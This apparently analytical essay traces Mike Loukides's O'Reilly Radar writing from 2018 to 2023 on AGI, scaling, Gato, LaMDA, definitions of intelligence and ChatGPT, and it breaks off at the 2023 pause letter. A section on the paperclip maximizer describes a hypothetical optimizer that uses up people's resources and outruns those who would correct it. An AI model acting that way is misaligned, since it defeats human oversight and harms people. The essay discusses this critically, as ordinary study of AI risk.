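# Mike Loukides on artificial general intelligence and AI hype

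## Mike Loukides, O'Reilly Radar and his AI essays before mid-2022

Mike Loukides writes about technology for O'Reilly Radar, the commentary site of the publisher and training company O'Reilly Media. Many of his essays concern artificial intelligence, and several criticize the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term that usually means an AI system able to match or exceed people at nearly all intellectual tasks. He holds that the term has no usable definition, and that both excitement and fear about AGI distract from what AI systems do well and from the harm they already cause. He came to this position gradually. In June 2018 he thought that software with general abilities could be built, though not soon, but a year later he wrote that it might never exist.

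### The writer, the outlet and its business

Loukides is vice president of emerging tech content at O'Reilly Media, according to his author note at VentureBeat, which published his essay on AI and programming, *Don't quit your day job*. O'Reilly's page of his articles starts in June 2010 with "What is data science?" and runs to August 2026. AI first appears in the titles in November 2014, with "Artificial intelligence: summoning the demon", and in 2016 he and Ben Lorica published an explainer called "What is Artificial Intelligence?" He also wrote about passwords, synthetic biology, management and programming languages, so he came to the AGI debate as a generalist who had spent years explaining new tools to the people who would use them.

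That page mixes essays, which are arguments written mostly in the first person, with a monthly list called "Radar Trends to Watch". The list covers developments that O'Reilly describes as ones "we find important or interesting", with a sentence or two of comment on each. The February 2022 list includes an item on InstructGPT, an OpenAI model with 1.3 billion parameters compared with its predecessor's 175 billion, and another on MIT research into when human experts should accept an AI system's predictions. Such entries are good evidence of what Loukides had noticed but reveal little about what he thought of it, so the positions traced below come from the essays.

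Judging by its subjects, Radar's readers are people who build and run software. O'Reilly's *RSS Feeds* offers separate subscriptions for programming, security, operations, software architecture and AI. By July 2026 O'Reilly was also sending Radar out by email, with articles by many authors on topics such as how to teach coding when AI can write the code. The company also sells access to an online learning platform, which thousands of enterprises and millions of individuals use, according to *Tim O'Reilly*, a Modern CTO Podcast interview with the company's founder.

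O'Reilly therefore has money at stake in how its readers think about AI. It has advertised live courses on its Radar pages with titles like "Generative AI for Presentations", and an advertisement for its learning platform appears in the middle of two of the essays discussed below. The company was already running a conference on artificial intelligence in 2018, before the current generation of chatbots. In 2025 Tim O'Reilly opened an online event for programmers that had more than 20,000 sign-ups. In his remarks, which the company published as *AI and Programming*, he complained about the "persistent narrative" that AI will replace programmers.

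A training business does best if customers believe that AI is useful, that using it well takes skill, and that people who acquire the skill will still have jobs. It does worse if AI turns out to be a fad, or becomes so capable that nobody needs the course. Loukides's general view that AI offers good tools but not AGI suits such a business fairly well. This does not make his arguments wrong, and he may well have held the same views at another employer, but the arguments need to be convincing without relying on his reputation as a disinterested observer.

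### Language models, AGI and scaling

A large language model is a neural network (a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values, called parameters) that engineers train on text to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. During training, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually did. Training thus reduces the average of $-\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$, a penalty that grows as the model assigns less probability to the true next token $x_t$. To produce text, the model selects a likely token, appends it and predicts again. TechTalks' *The understanding debate* (2022) describes Gopher, a model from the AI laboratory DeepMind with 280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens of training text, and a window of 2,048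 tokens on which each prediction could draw. Developers usually train such a model further to follow instructions, as OpenAI did to make InstructGPT.

AGI is harder to define. The term contrasts with "narrow" systems such as AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go but could do nothing else. A general system would handle Go, contract law, a chemistry problem and a task nobody had prepared it for. People disagree about the rest. Some compare the machine with an average adult and others with an expert in each field; some include physical work and others don't; some care mainly about how quickly it learns. A separate term, superintelligence, means a hypothetical system far more capable than any human at nearly everything. The disagreement about what AGI means later became the basis of what may be called Loukides's definition argument. He argued in 2022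 that "general intelligence" is an empty phrase because intelligence has no single definition.

Scaling means improving a model by using more parameters, data and computing power. It made AGI look nearer to some researchers because it improved models steadily and across many tasks. DeepMind (2021) trained a family of models ranging from 44 million parameters to Gopher's 280 billion and found that larger models scored higher in reading comprehension, fact-checking and identifying toxic language. Logical and mathematical reasoning improved less. Other companies had built larger models, including a Google system with 1.6 trillion parameters and one from Alibaba with 10 trillion (Fortune, 2021). Fortune also reported that several people at OpenAI, among others, inferred that ever larger language models should eventually reach AGI because most human knowledge is encoded in language.

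The doubtful step in that inference is the one from predicting text to understanding it. In its notes for an interview with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, the podcast Clearer Thinking (2022) asked why GPT-3 seemed to understand so many things when OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word. Supporters of scaling answer that good prediction requires understanding, since nobody can reliably guess the next line of a proof without some grasp of the mathematics. Opponents answer that a model trained on text alone learns the form of language without its meaning, because it has no experience of the world the words describe. A middle group accepts AGI as a goal but doubts that scaling will reach it. The literary scholar Ted Underwood mentions Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, as someone who thinks AGI will take a radically different approach. Underwood adds that he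 is not sure he believes in "absolutely general intelligence", a doubt close to the one Loukides would develop.

### 2018: a machine that plays Go and a machine that wants to

None of this appeared in Loukides's 2018 essays. The AI he had in mind played games, classified images and wrote short news reports from data feeds. *AI's desire*, from 26 June 2018, opens with the programmer and essayist Ellen Ullman, whose book *Life in Code* criticizes AI researchers for treating intelligence as something that doesn't need a body. Loukides takes up her question of what an AI would want.

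Loukides concedes at the start that he expects computers eventually to do "just about anything" better than he can. He objects to AI hype because the successes are separate, so the program that plays Go cannot fetch the mail. But he regards the gap as "fundamentally an integration problem", which would make general intelligence a long engineering project rather than a mystery. Once engineers have solved the individual pieces, they should be able to assemble them into a whole.

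Loukides expected generality to come from combining specialized systems, an idea that has not held up well and already looked doubtful before the debates of 2022. DeepMind tested Gopher on 152 tasks, but its engineers had not built 152 modules and connected them. They trained one network to predict text, and it gained a good deal of breadth as a result. Text tasks are very different from fetching the mail, but the first substantial progress toward generality still came from training a single network rather than combining specialists.

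Loukides has trouble imagining a machine with desires. Connect AlphaGo to a smart speaker and a camera, he writes, and it could call out to passers-by and offer them a game. He doubts that this would amount to wanting to play, and he is not sure what it means to ask whether the system wants to play. A program might detect that its failure rate had risen and put itself back into training, but he cannot picture it practising the piano for the sake of practising. He also cannot imagine a robot feeling pain, though engineers can fit one with sensors and make it cry out when injured.

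Beyond reporting what he can imagine, Loukides objects that somebody built the machine and can look inside it. He puts this as a paradox: interiority "doesn't exist if you can see the interior". He says the obstacle is the "substrate", the material the mind is made of, but he extends the point to computers made of DNA, so the material cannot really be the obstacle.

That principle is doubtful for two reasons. Surgery and brain scans reveal a fair amount of what is inside a person, yet no one concludes from this that people have no desires. The builders of a neural network also understand less of it than the principle implies. They wrote the training procedure and can print out every parameter, but the printout does not explain why the system chooses one move over another. Loukides reports a reply from the roboticist Cynthia Breazeal, relayed by Ullman, that machines may have desires unlike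 human ones, such as for fuel or repair. He closes by asking whether the limit lies in what people can build or only in his own imagination.

In 2018, Loukides treated whether AI could want anything as an open question and as separate from AGI, since a system could do everything a person does without wanting to do any of it. He returned to the question with much more confidence in 2025 and 2026, when he made the volition argument, that AI systems differ from people because they cannot want or enjoy anything.

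Six weeks after that essay, he was less sure about the engineering too. In *Why we need to think differently about AI*, Loukides (2018) wrote that the field's successes all concerned "specific, well-defined problems" and that general intelligence or creativity seemed no closer than a decade before. He blamed abstraction, which he described as compressing a messy world into rules a machine can follow. (He located these rules in a trained model's "hyperparameters", but those are the settings engineers choose before training; the learned rules are in the parameters.) The compression leaves things out. For example, an image classifier may be more accurate than people but have no way to answer "I don't know", which people say all the time.

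This essay contains the early form of the definition argument, which Loukides credits to the writer David Chapman. Chapman asks how to tell whether AI is making progress. He places AI in a gap between science, engineering, mathematics, philosophy and design, and adds a sixth ingredient, spectacle, by which he means giving good demos. People have only fuzzy ideas of what their own intelligence is. Without a scientific model or a working engineering standard, they judge AI by the demo, decide that it looks sort of intelligent, and accept it. Loukides thinks this is just good enough for people to deceive themselves.

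He adds an example from animal research. Scientists test parrots and gorillas on the things humans are good at, though a human would do badly if tested on what parrots are good at. If that is right, a single scale of intelligence with people near the top measures likeness to people. This is a better argument than the one about fuzziness, because many concepts with fuzzy edges, such as health, are still useful. The animal example suggests a more serious problem for AGI, which is that intelligence is not a single quantity that a machine can have more or less of.

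A defender of AGI could reply that the usual definition refers to tasks people do and makes no claim about intelligence as such. It is meant to measure likeness to human ability, and one can count the tasks without a theory of the mind. Loukides did not take up that reply in 2018. He also claimed that general intelligence was no closer than it had been ten years earlier, but it is hard to see how he could know that if nobody can say what general intelligence is.

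As a remedy, Loukides offers a provocative idea more than a worked-out plan. He suggests that AI's errors may matter more than its correct answers, at least in art, where he argues that a piece that breaks the rules of music is worth more than another imitation of Mozart. He finds support in Alan Turing's 1950 paper on the imitation game, in which a computer tries to pass for a human in written conversation. The computer does not always answer correctly, and in Turing's example it gets a sum wrong by 100.

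### 2019: paper clips now and paper clips later

The next essay moved from whether AGI was possible to whether anyone should worry about it. Its title came from a well-known thought experiment in which someone gives a very capable AI system the single goal of making as many paper clips as it can. The system has no ill will towards people, but it pursues that goal so effectively that it uses up the resources they need to live.

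The philosopher Nick Bostrom first described the paperclip maximizer in 2003. The Alignment Forum's *Paperclip maximizer* explains that he chose paper clips because nobody is likely to build such a machine and nobody has strong feelings about the product. This keeps attention on the argument that a harmless-sounding goal can be lethal in a strong enough optimizer. Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, reports that Bostrom also wanted to stop people from picturing a superintelligence as a very clever human with human motives.

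In *Maximizing paper clips*, published on 10 June, Loukides (2019) uses the story differently, following Tim O'Reilly and the novelist Charlie Stross, who both argue that the maximizers are already here. Corporations push up share prices regardless of the harm to people or the environment, and financial markets run on automated systems that no one fully controls. Trading software malfunctioned in the "flash crash" of 2010 and sent American share prices plunging, but O'Reilly sees a greater danger in the same systems working as intended. Loukides finds Bostrom's version frustrating. He writes that "We don't have–and may never have" an AGI, and that talking about one is a way of avoiding problems such as global warming. He cites the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compares such worries to fretting about overpopulation on Mars.

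Loukides makes two claims in the essay that are hard to reconcile. The first is that attention to future AI diverts attention from present harm. His only evidence is the example of Elon Musk, who warns about AI while running companies that Loukides regards as maximizers themselves. This is a claim about how people behave, and it could be false, since someone who has taken Bostrom's story seriously may be quicker to notice a company chasing a bad target. The second claim is that present and future problems are "really the same", so that getting today's systems under control will "inevitably" produce the tools for tomorrow's. But if the problems are the same, then thinking about either one is thinking about both, and the charge of diversion is much weaker.

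The word "inevitably" is also too strong. Governments can fine a corporation, sue it or break it up, and it depends at every step on employees who can refuse. Bostrom's machine is dangerous because it is more capable than the people who would correct it. Some lessons would surely transfer, especially about choosing what to maximize. But Loukides assumes that methods that work on an organization made of people would also control a system that outwits people, which is the point in dispute.

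The essay also raises a problem for Loukides's later thinking. He says the corporate maximizers "aren't intelligent by any standard", yet he thinks their actions may well make the planet uninhabitable. This implies that an optimizer can cause harm without general intelligence or an inner life. Bostrom's machine does not have to want paper clips the way a person wants plums for breakfast; it only has to select whatever actions lead to more paper clips. If Loukides is right about corporations, proving that machines cannot desire anything would do little to show that they are safe.

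His essays over the next two and a half years ranged widely. O'Reilly published "The Wrong Question" on 9 February 2021. Judging by its subtitle, the essay is about the argument over social media and free speech rather than AGI. The dispute over what language models understand was well under way when O'Reilly published his "Intelligence and Comprehension" on 15 February 2022, with the subtitle "What does it mean to say a computer model 'understands'?"

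## 2022: Gato, LaMDA and the argument that intelligence has no single definition

In 2018 Loukides expected general ability to come from joining specialized systems. In May 2022 DeepMind announced Gato, a single network that did hundreds of unrelated tasks, and a month later a Google engineer's claim that the chatbot LaMDA was sentient became international news. Loukides responded to both in June. In September he presented his full argument that nobody should be talking about "general intelligence".

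### Gato and LaMDA

DeepMind's Gato was a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, with about 1.2 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's *A Generalist Agent* (2022) describes how this one network could caption images, chat, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. The engineers converted all the data, including words, pieces of images, button presses and the movements of a robot's joints, into a single sequence of tokens. They trained the network to predict only the tokens that represented text or actions. To use Gato, an operator could begin with a recorded demonstration of the task. The network then received an observation, predicted an action one token at a time, sent the action to the game or robot, and received the next observation. It could use only the latest 1,024 tokens.

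DeepMind trained Gato on 604 tasks, largely by having it imitate recordings of other programs that already did them well. On about 450 of them it got more than half of the expert's score, on a scale where zero is the score of a program acting at random. Gato was a middling performer over a very wide range of tasks. A writer for The Next Web compared it to a games console that stores 600 games. The comparison is a little unfair, because a console keeps its games separate and Gato used the same parameters for everything, but it raises the good question of whether learning one task helped Gato with the others. In DeepMind's own tests, earlier training helped Gato learn some new tasks and did little for others.

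Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind, responded to The Next Web on Twitter on 14 May: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" In the same tweet he called for smarter memory, more kinds of data and more efficient computing, and he expected research on these problems to deliver AGI, though many critics took him to mean that bigger networks would be enough. He ruled out any need for "philosophy about symbols", a remark aimed at people like the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who thinks that neural networks also need explicit symbolic reasoning. If scaling includes improvements in memory, data and computing, de Freitas's claim is more plausible but much harder to refute, since almost any later advance could count as scaling.

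He had some grounds for optimism. DeepMind had trained Gato in three sizes, and the largest clearly performed best, according to The Decoder's *General AI through scaling*. The article also covers the response of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who wrote on 17 May that "there is no such thing as AGI" because even humans are specialized. LeCun thought "human level AI" might be a useful goal. He considered scaling necessary but thought some basic concepts were missing, such as how a machine could learn how the world works by watching it, as babies do.

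The second episode concerned LaMDA, Google's language model for dialogue. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, published conversations in which LaMDA's replies expressed worries about the future and a wish for people to respect it as a person. He took this as a sign of sentience, the capacity to feel. The transcript is weak evidence, because Lemoine edited several sessions together and at one point asked a question that assumed LaMDA was sentient. A network trained to produce plausible dialogue will tend to answer such a question as if the assumption were true. Google placed him on paid leave and told reporters that the evidence did not support his claim, Vice reported. It later fired him, according to The New York Times' *A.I. Is Not Sentient. Why Do People Say It Is?* (2022).

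AI researchers on Twitter agreed that LaMDA was not sentient, but they argued over who was to blame for Lemoine's mistake. Fortune (2022) reported that some faulted the companies for inflated claims, since their own scientists had called very large language models a step toward AGI.

### Two replies in June

O'Reilly published Loukides's "Closer to AGI?" on 7 June. He grants that skeptics can't dismiss Gato, a model with 600 abilities, the way they could dismiss IBM's Deep Blue after it beat Garry Kasparov, by saying that it could only play chess. But he thinks it premature to discuss AGI without a good definition of intelligence, because people wouldn't recognize AGI if they had it. He adds that intelligence seems to require the ability to disobey, an early form of his volition argument.

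Most of the essay is about whether scaling could work even if the goal made sense. GPT-3 had written an article about the United Methodist Church with several basic errors, including a claim that the church's general conference meets every year, when it meets every four. Loukides guesses that a few gigabytes of church documents would fix the problem, but asks whether a model would need a million or a billion such datasets to be accurate on any conceivable topic. He concludes that "scale isn't going to help." He would rather take a general model of modest size and train it further for one job, such as psychotherapy or religious news. He would also like a chess program that could explain which moves it rejected and why, which would take two abilities, chess and language, rather than 600. His examples of the specialized approach are GitHub's programming assistant Copilot and his employer's product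 O'Reilly Answers, which he mentions four times.

Only half of this proved correct. Further training on top of a general model did become standard practice, but developers used it to make general models better at nearly everything. They did not need a separate dataset for each topic because much of what a model learns in one area carries over to others, whereas Loukides had counted topics as if a model had to learn each one from scratch. A model that can search the web also does not need to memorize the Methodist calendar.

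Loukides also makes a concession in the essay that he did not follow up. Borrowing LeCun's point, he says that he can play chess and Go but not xiangqi, and the piano but not the violin, so his own intelligence is not general either. The argument is then "really about terminology", and Gato could be a step toward human-level intelligence without being a step toward general intelligence. A defender of AGI can accept this, drop the word "general", and still ask when machines will match people.

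Radar published a second critique of de Freitas that summer, *Scaling False Peaks* (Henney, 2022), which asks whether AGI is just AI for N tasks with a large enough N. Henney finds the goal vague and suspects that the route is wrong too. In his experience, a method works up to some size and then a different one has to replace it, since nobody gets from a small shop to Amazon with bigger spreadsheets. He also points out that a human brain consumes up to 10 megawatt-hours in a lifetime, about a hundredth of his estimate for training GPT-3. The comparison somewhat favors the brain, because millions of people can use a model that was trained once.

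By the time Loukides wrote about LaMDA, he had lost patience with the question. In *"Sentience" is the Wrong Question*, subtitled "We need to be talking about access", Loukides (2022) says briefly that Lemoine was taken in by "his own willingness to believe" and that de Freitas was wrong, then turns to what AI companies owe the public.

In the case for access that O'Reilly published on 21 June, Loukides appeals to reproducibility, the requirement that other scientists can repeat an experiment and get the same result. Facebook had released its largest language model, OPT-175B, with detailed notes on its training, but no university had the hardware to train it again. Loukides doubts that even Google could have, because the model was tied so closely to Facebook's infrastructure. He considers the best available substitute to be letting outsiders query the models, so that they can see the failures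 as well as the examples a company picks for its announcements. Google had not allowed this for LaMDA, as OpenAI had for GPT-3, and so, he writes, the public could have only imaginary fears about it.

This is the most practical of the three essays, and Google moved toward his position within about two months by deciding to open LaMDA to outsiders, as The Algorithmic Bridge's *Google Is Making LaMDA Available* reports. The Lemoine affair is an awkward example for him, though, because Lemoine had far more access to LaMDA than any member of the public and still became convinced that it was sentient. Access helps when many people with different expectations probe a system and compare notes, but it does not protect any one of them from being fooled. Loukides was also too quick to say that talk of programmers losing their jobs had "dried up" once people had tried Copilot, since Tim O'Reilly was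 still arguing against such talk three years later.

### "The Problem with Intelligence"

The definition argument appears in full in an essay of 13 September. Loukides (2022), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, begins from the complaint that discussions of AGI go nowhere because people have only partial definitions of intelligence, each tied to a context. (He credits LaMDA to DeepMind here, though in June he had correctly credited Google.)

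Loukides starts with animals, noting that people call dogs intelligent because they can learn to sit and fetch, but don't call cats unintelligent for doing neither. The psychologist Irene Pepperberg showed that her parrots could grasp numbers and coin words, such as "banerry" for an apple. Loukides admires the work but wonders whether it tests the right thing, a worry he had already raised in 2018. He gives the example of the boreal chickadee, which stores as many as 80,000 seeds in different places and remembers where they are, though no one considers humans less intelligent because they can't do this.

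From this he draws the most important claim in the essay, that definitions of intelligence are "different in kind" and not merely in how much they demand. He sees no single scale on which a parrot might need a score of 0.3 and a self-driving car 0.99. GPT-3 could write a good answer about soaring on air currents, but he cannot see what that answer would have to do with an eagle's grasp of flight. Standards for machines vary in the same way. Amazon's recommendations succeed if a customer wants one of the ten products on the screen, while a car that made the right choice one time in ten would be a disaster.

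He next makes the political point that humans get to define intelligence, and that controlling the definition has long been a source of power. He refers readers to what Americans wrote in the 19th century about the intelligence of women, Asians, Africans, the Irish and Italians. He adds that modern intelligence tests may measure little more than skill at taking tests, and that mathematical, linguistic and artistic ability rarely go together in one person. That last claim is doubtful, because psychologists have found for over a century that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, though the correlation is far from perfect and its cause is disputed. The correlation was found in people, and it gives little reason to expect the same pattern in machines.

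Loukides then returns to Turing's paper on the imitation game, which he had already used in 2018. He notes that the word "intelligence" occurs only once in the body of the paper, where it refers to a human experimenter. In his reading, Turing cared more about the quality of the conversation than about correct answers or mastery of many fields. Loukides is right about the word count, but Turing's example does not help the argument much. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with a game that a machine could win or lose. Someone following Turing's approach would respond to the vagueness of "AGI" by proposing a test.

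Loukides instead recommends giving up the general term. He concludes that intelligence "doesn't have any single definition, and shouldn't", because it is always specific to an application. The phrase "general intelligence" is therefore empty, since it assumes a single definition. He thinks dropping it would lose little and would free engineers to define success separately for each project, which he says they already do. Behind the "link-bait claims" about general intelligence and sentience, he sees computer scientists working against well-defined benchmarks and extending what computers can do. He calls a model that works in over 600 contexts "an important achievement" and considers the question of whether it is generally intelligent a "side show".

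### Testing the argument

The argument's weak step is from "no single definition" to "nothing general". The decathlon's ten events have units as different in kind as any in Loukides's essay, and nobody can convert seconds over the hurdles into meters with a javelin. People can still recognize an all-round athlete as someone good at most of the events. Similarly, suppose that each task $i$ has its own measure of success $s_i$ and pass mark $\tau_i$. A system is general over a set of tasks $T$ if $s_i \ge \tau_i$ for nearly every $i$ in $T$. This definition needs no common unit and no theory of what intelligence is.

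It does need someone to choose the tasks and the pass marks, and here Loukides has a strong point. An announcement that AGI has arrived may depend on those choices as heavily as a decathlon record depends on the scoring table. Officials use the table to turn times and distances into points, and the table is a convention. When they replaced it in 1985, Daley Thompson's 1984 performance moved ahead of Jürgen Hingsen's as the world record, although neither man's times and distances had changed.

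One attempt to avoid such choices dates from 2007. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and gave it a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $E$ is a set of computable environments, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward, between 0 and 1, in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones. In principle the formula applies equally to a parrot, a thermostat and Gato. Legg and Hutter published this definition fifteen years before Loukides's essay, so it is a counterexample if he means that nobody can give a single definition of intelligence.

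The measure is hard to use because no program can compute $K$ for every environment, so nobody can work out an agent's exact score. The value of $K$ also depends on the programming language chosen, and changing the language can reverse the ranking of two agents. An environment that takes 100 more bits to describe gets about $10^{30}$ times less weight, so driving a car through a city hardly matters next to a trivial puzzle. Weighting all tasks equally would not help, because a well-known theorem in machine learning shows that every learning method does equally well when averaged over all logically possible tasks. A measure of intelligence therefore has to treat some tasks as more important than others. Loukides is right to that extent when he claims that intelligence is specific to an application, but the chosen tasks can still cover a very broad range.

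Another common reply is that powered flight advanced without an agreed definition of flight. The Wright brothers needed measurements of lift and a way to steer, but they didn't need to settle whether gliding counts as flying. This reply counters the idea that engineers must define a goal before they can approach it, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether the goal has been reached. People still disagree about who flew first, even though they agree on what the machines did. The Wrights' aircraft took off from a rail in 1903, and admirers of the Brazilian aviator Alberto Santos-Dumont argue that his 1906 takeoff on wheels in Paris should count as the first flight.

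People who want to discuss AGI can say what they mean by it. Windows on Theory's *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022), a blog post written between the Loukides essays of June and September, acknowledges at the start that the term has no agreed meaning. It might mean a system with a perfect score on school and IQ tests, or one that can replace many workers. The post then gives rough estimates of what scaling would involve. This approach is reasonable as long as nobody later swaps one meaning for the other.

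In February 2026, *Nature* published an invited comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks that challenges Loukides's position. They argue that AGI has already arrived, according to Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California San Diego. They define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. According to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, they concede that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary" but say that clear cases are enough, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't. People judge one another's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving without examining how anyone's brain works, and Chen and colleagues think that language models pass by the same standard.

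This is a good answer to the complaint about definitions, since people learn most words from clear cases, but it doesn't fully answer Loukides. In the comments at Daily Nous, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran points out that Chen and colleagues set aside the view that even humans lack general intelligence, as too far removed from most discussion of AI. But LeCun had put that view at the center of the Gato debate, and Loukides built on it. Another commenter, Daniel Story, notes that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, then dismiss the demand for a body as biased toward humans, even though moving about is something humans do. If "general" means "about as broad as a person", then people are a clear case by definition, and the choice of tasks is arguably unfair to other animals, such as the chickadee.

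The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects in the same discussion that behavior cannot define intelligence. He argues that a table listing a reply to every possible input would pass any written test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. He may be right about the word "intelligent", but the dispute over AGI is mostly about what machines will be able to do, and a table that could do every office job would matter as much in that dispute as a mind that could.

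Scholars have also addressed the argument's points about scales and politics. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* defines "general intelligence" as the ability to reach many different goals in many different settings, and argues that no single number can capture it without arbitrary choices. This supports Loukides's objection to ranking parrots, people and programs on a single scale, but keeps the term he wants to discard. It also weakens his use of GPT-3's blunders. If machine abilities are distributed differently from human ones, even a very capable system can be expected to fail sometimes at things people find obvious, and such a failure does not by itself show that the system lacks general intelligence.

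Researchers who have sorted the many definitions of AGI into a taxonomy lend support to his political point. They find that people often present a definition as technical when it contains choices about which abilities, and whose, are worth having. "Stop Treating AGI as the North Star Goal of AI Research", a related paper introduced in Cybernetic Forests' *What's the point of AGI?*, describes the concept as weakly defined and a poor guide for the field. The taxonomy researchers want the public to take part in deciding what machine intelligence should be, while Loukides would leave the decision to each engineering project. His proposal is in tension with his own account of the history, because if defining intelligence is a form of power, he would give that power to the people who build the product.

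His confidence in benchmarks has a similar problem. Developers tune their models to published tests, and a fixed test covers only the tasks its designers thought of. But people hope or fear that a general system will cope with tasks nobody planned for. The novelist Robin Sloan, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), says that earlier landmarks such as AlphaGo were each trained for a particular purpose, whereas training language models unexpectedly produced something general. Loukides lists "a language model" as one application alongside a search engine and a robotic bird, but it fits badly there because a single language model can write code, translate a letter and explain a contract.

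Loukides's advice has held up better than his conclusion. Anna Ivanova, a psychologist at Georgia Tech, told IEEE Spectrum about a panel on which one speaker said that AGI might never happen and another said that it already had. They were almost certainly using different criteria. The magazine recommends that the term usually come with "an asterisk, and a benchmark", which is close to what Loukides asks of engineers. But he was wrong to call the breadth of these systems a side show. Employers deciding whom to hire have good reason to care how many jobs one program can do, and so do regulators who cannot test it for every use.

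## 2023 and 2024: his response to ChatGPT, the call for a pause and the new hype

ChatGPT considerably raised Loukides's opinion of language models but barely changed his opinion of AGI. OpenAI released the chatbot in November 2022, two months after he had called "general intelligence" an empty phrase. Over the next two years he stopped doubting that machines could handle logic and, for a while, stopped doubting that they could create anything. His essays from this period seldom mentioned AGI by name, and he dealt with it mostly by criticizing people who feared a superhuman machine.

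### A guide to ChatGPT

O'Reilly published Loukides's guide to the new models, *What Are ChatGPT and Its Friends?*, on 23 March 2023, nine days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Loukides (2023) ranks the models among the biggest technological leaps of his lifetime, "maybe even bigger than the personal computer or the web." Nine months earlier he had written that scale wasn't going to help. He still doubts in the guide that size is what matters, and cites DeepMind's Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and outperformed models several times larger. But DeepMind got that result by training a smaller network on far more text, which is also a kind of scaling.

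Loukides explains transformers with a pair of sentences. In "She poured water from the pitcher to the cup until it was full", "it" refers to the cup, but if "empty" replaces "full", "it" refers to the pitcher. Transformers can tell the difference because a mechanism called attention lets them connect words that are far apart. After the first round of training, people judge the model's answers, and engineers turn those judgments into a score for further training. He says this makes ChatGPT fairly well behaved but is far from "bulletproof".

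His main warning is that ChatGPT is "a language model, not a 'truth' model." OpenAI optimized it to sound plausible, so he finds it surprising that it gets answers right more often than not, though he mentions estimates that about 30% of its statements were false. Supporters of scaling argue that predicting text well takes some knowledge of its subject, and his surprise suggests that his explanation leaves this point out.

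Loukides asked ChatGPT whether 9,999,960,800,038,127 is prime. It correctly answered no but repeatedly got the factors wrong; they are 99,999,787 and 99,999,821. He treats this as a right answer with a faulty explanation, though ChatGPT may have guessed. Only about one odd number in 18 of this size is prime, so always answering "not prime" would be right about 95% of the time. In another experiment, he showed ChatGPT passages by well-known English authors and asked whether a human or an AI had written them. It often recognized the passage but still said the author was probably an AI, especially with Shakespeare and Milton.

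He added that ChatGPT had "certainly passed the Turing test". In 2022 he had used Turing's paper to support his argument about definitions, because he thought Turing cared most about the quality of the conversation. Although ChatGPT could converse well, he drew no conclusion about its intelligence and warned readers that people tend to trust anything that sounds human and confident. The warning is sensible, but it leaves open what a machine would have to do to change his mind.

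Loukides's practical advice has aged better than his theory. He recommends ChatGPT for jobs where mistakes don't matter, such as product recommendations, or where they are useful, such as having students correct an essay it has written. For anything else, he tells companies to budget for people to check the output. He also asks whether errors are easier to find when they are common or rare. Rare errors may be harder to find, because a reader who finds nothing wrong on nine pages will probably skim the tenth. Willison (2025) covers a report for the Australian government that its publishers had to replace within three months to correct faulty citations, a weakness Loukides had listed in 2023. In *Why AI feels worse (even as it gets better)*, Jackson (2026) describes asking Google's Gemini for a replacement car bulb. Gemini answered that the car had no such bulb, and did not change its answer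 after he sent a photograph of the bulb.

### Hallucination and creativity

In *Artificial Creativity?* (O'Reilly, July 2022), Loukides denied that image generators such as OpenAI's DALL-E 2 were creative. He was less sure in *AI Hallucinations* (O'Reilly, 14 February 2023), because of a story he had heard about someone who asked ChatGPT to explain a piece of software. The explanation was excellent, except that it mentioned a feature of the programming language that did not exist. The feature made sense, and somebody could have built it. Loukides calls this "creativity–maybe not human creativity, but creativity nonetheless."

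Most developers want to get rid of "hallucinations", a model's confident inventions, but Loukides asks what would happen if they trained a model to hallucinate better. He argues that fiction consists of things that don't exist, and that David Copperfield did not exist until Dickens imagined him. He says great artists know the history of their art and change only one or two things about it, rather than producing novelty at random, and he thinks current models lack that sense of history. The idea develops his 2018 suggestion that an AI system's errors might matter more than its correct answers, at least in art.

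Creativity also requires judgment, which is harder than invention. Dickens knew that Copperfield was fictional and threw out sentences that didn't work. Accidental inventions can still be valuable. In 2025 the sheet-music company Soundslice added a feature because ChatGPT kept telling people that it already existed. ChatGPT  had presented the feature as fact, and the founder had to recognize that it was a good idea. Loukides asked whether a model could learn to make such judgments too.

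O'Reilly published Loukides's "Creativity Isn't Just Remixing" on 14 November 2023. Its subtitle, "Make It New", is a slogan associated with the poet Ezra Pound. By the following autumn, in *Henry Ford Does AI*, Loukides (2024) stood by an earlier remark that AI couldn't design a car without having seen one. But he also recalled that someone built a steam-powered tricycle in 1769, more than a century before Daimler and Benz. This history weakens the comparison with people, because human inventors also worked from carriages, engines and earlier failures. A fair test would give a model everything Benz had seen and nothing later.

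### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, dated its open letter 22 March 2023, the day before Loukides's guide came out. The signers asked all AI laboratories to pause "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the laboratories to spend that time agreeing on safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The signers included Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

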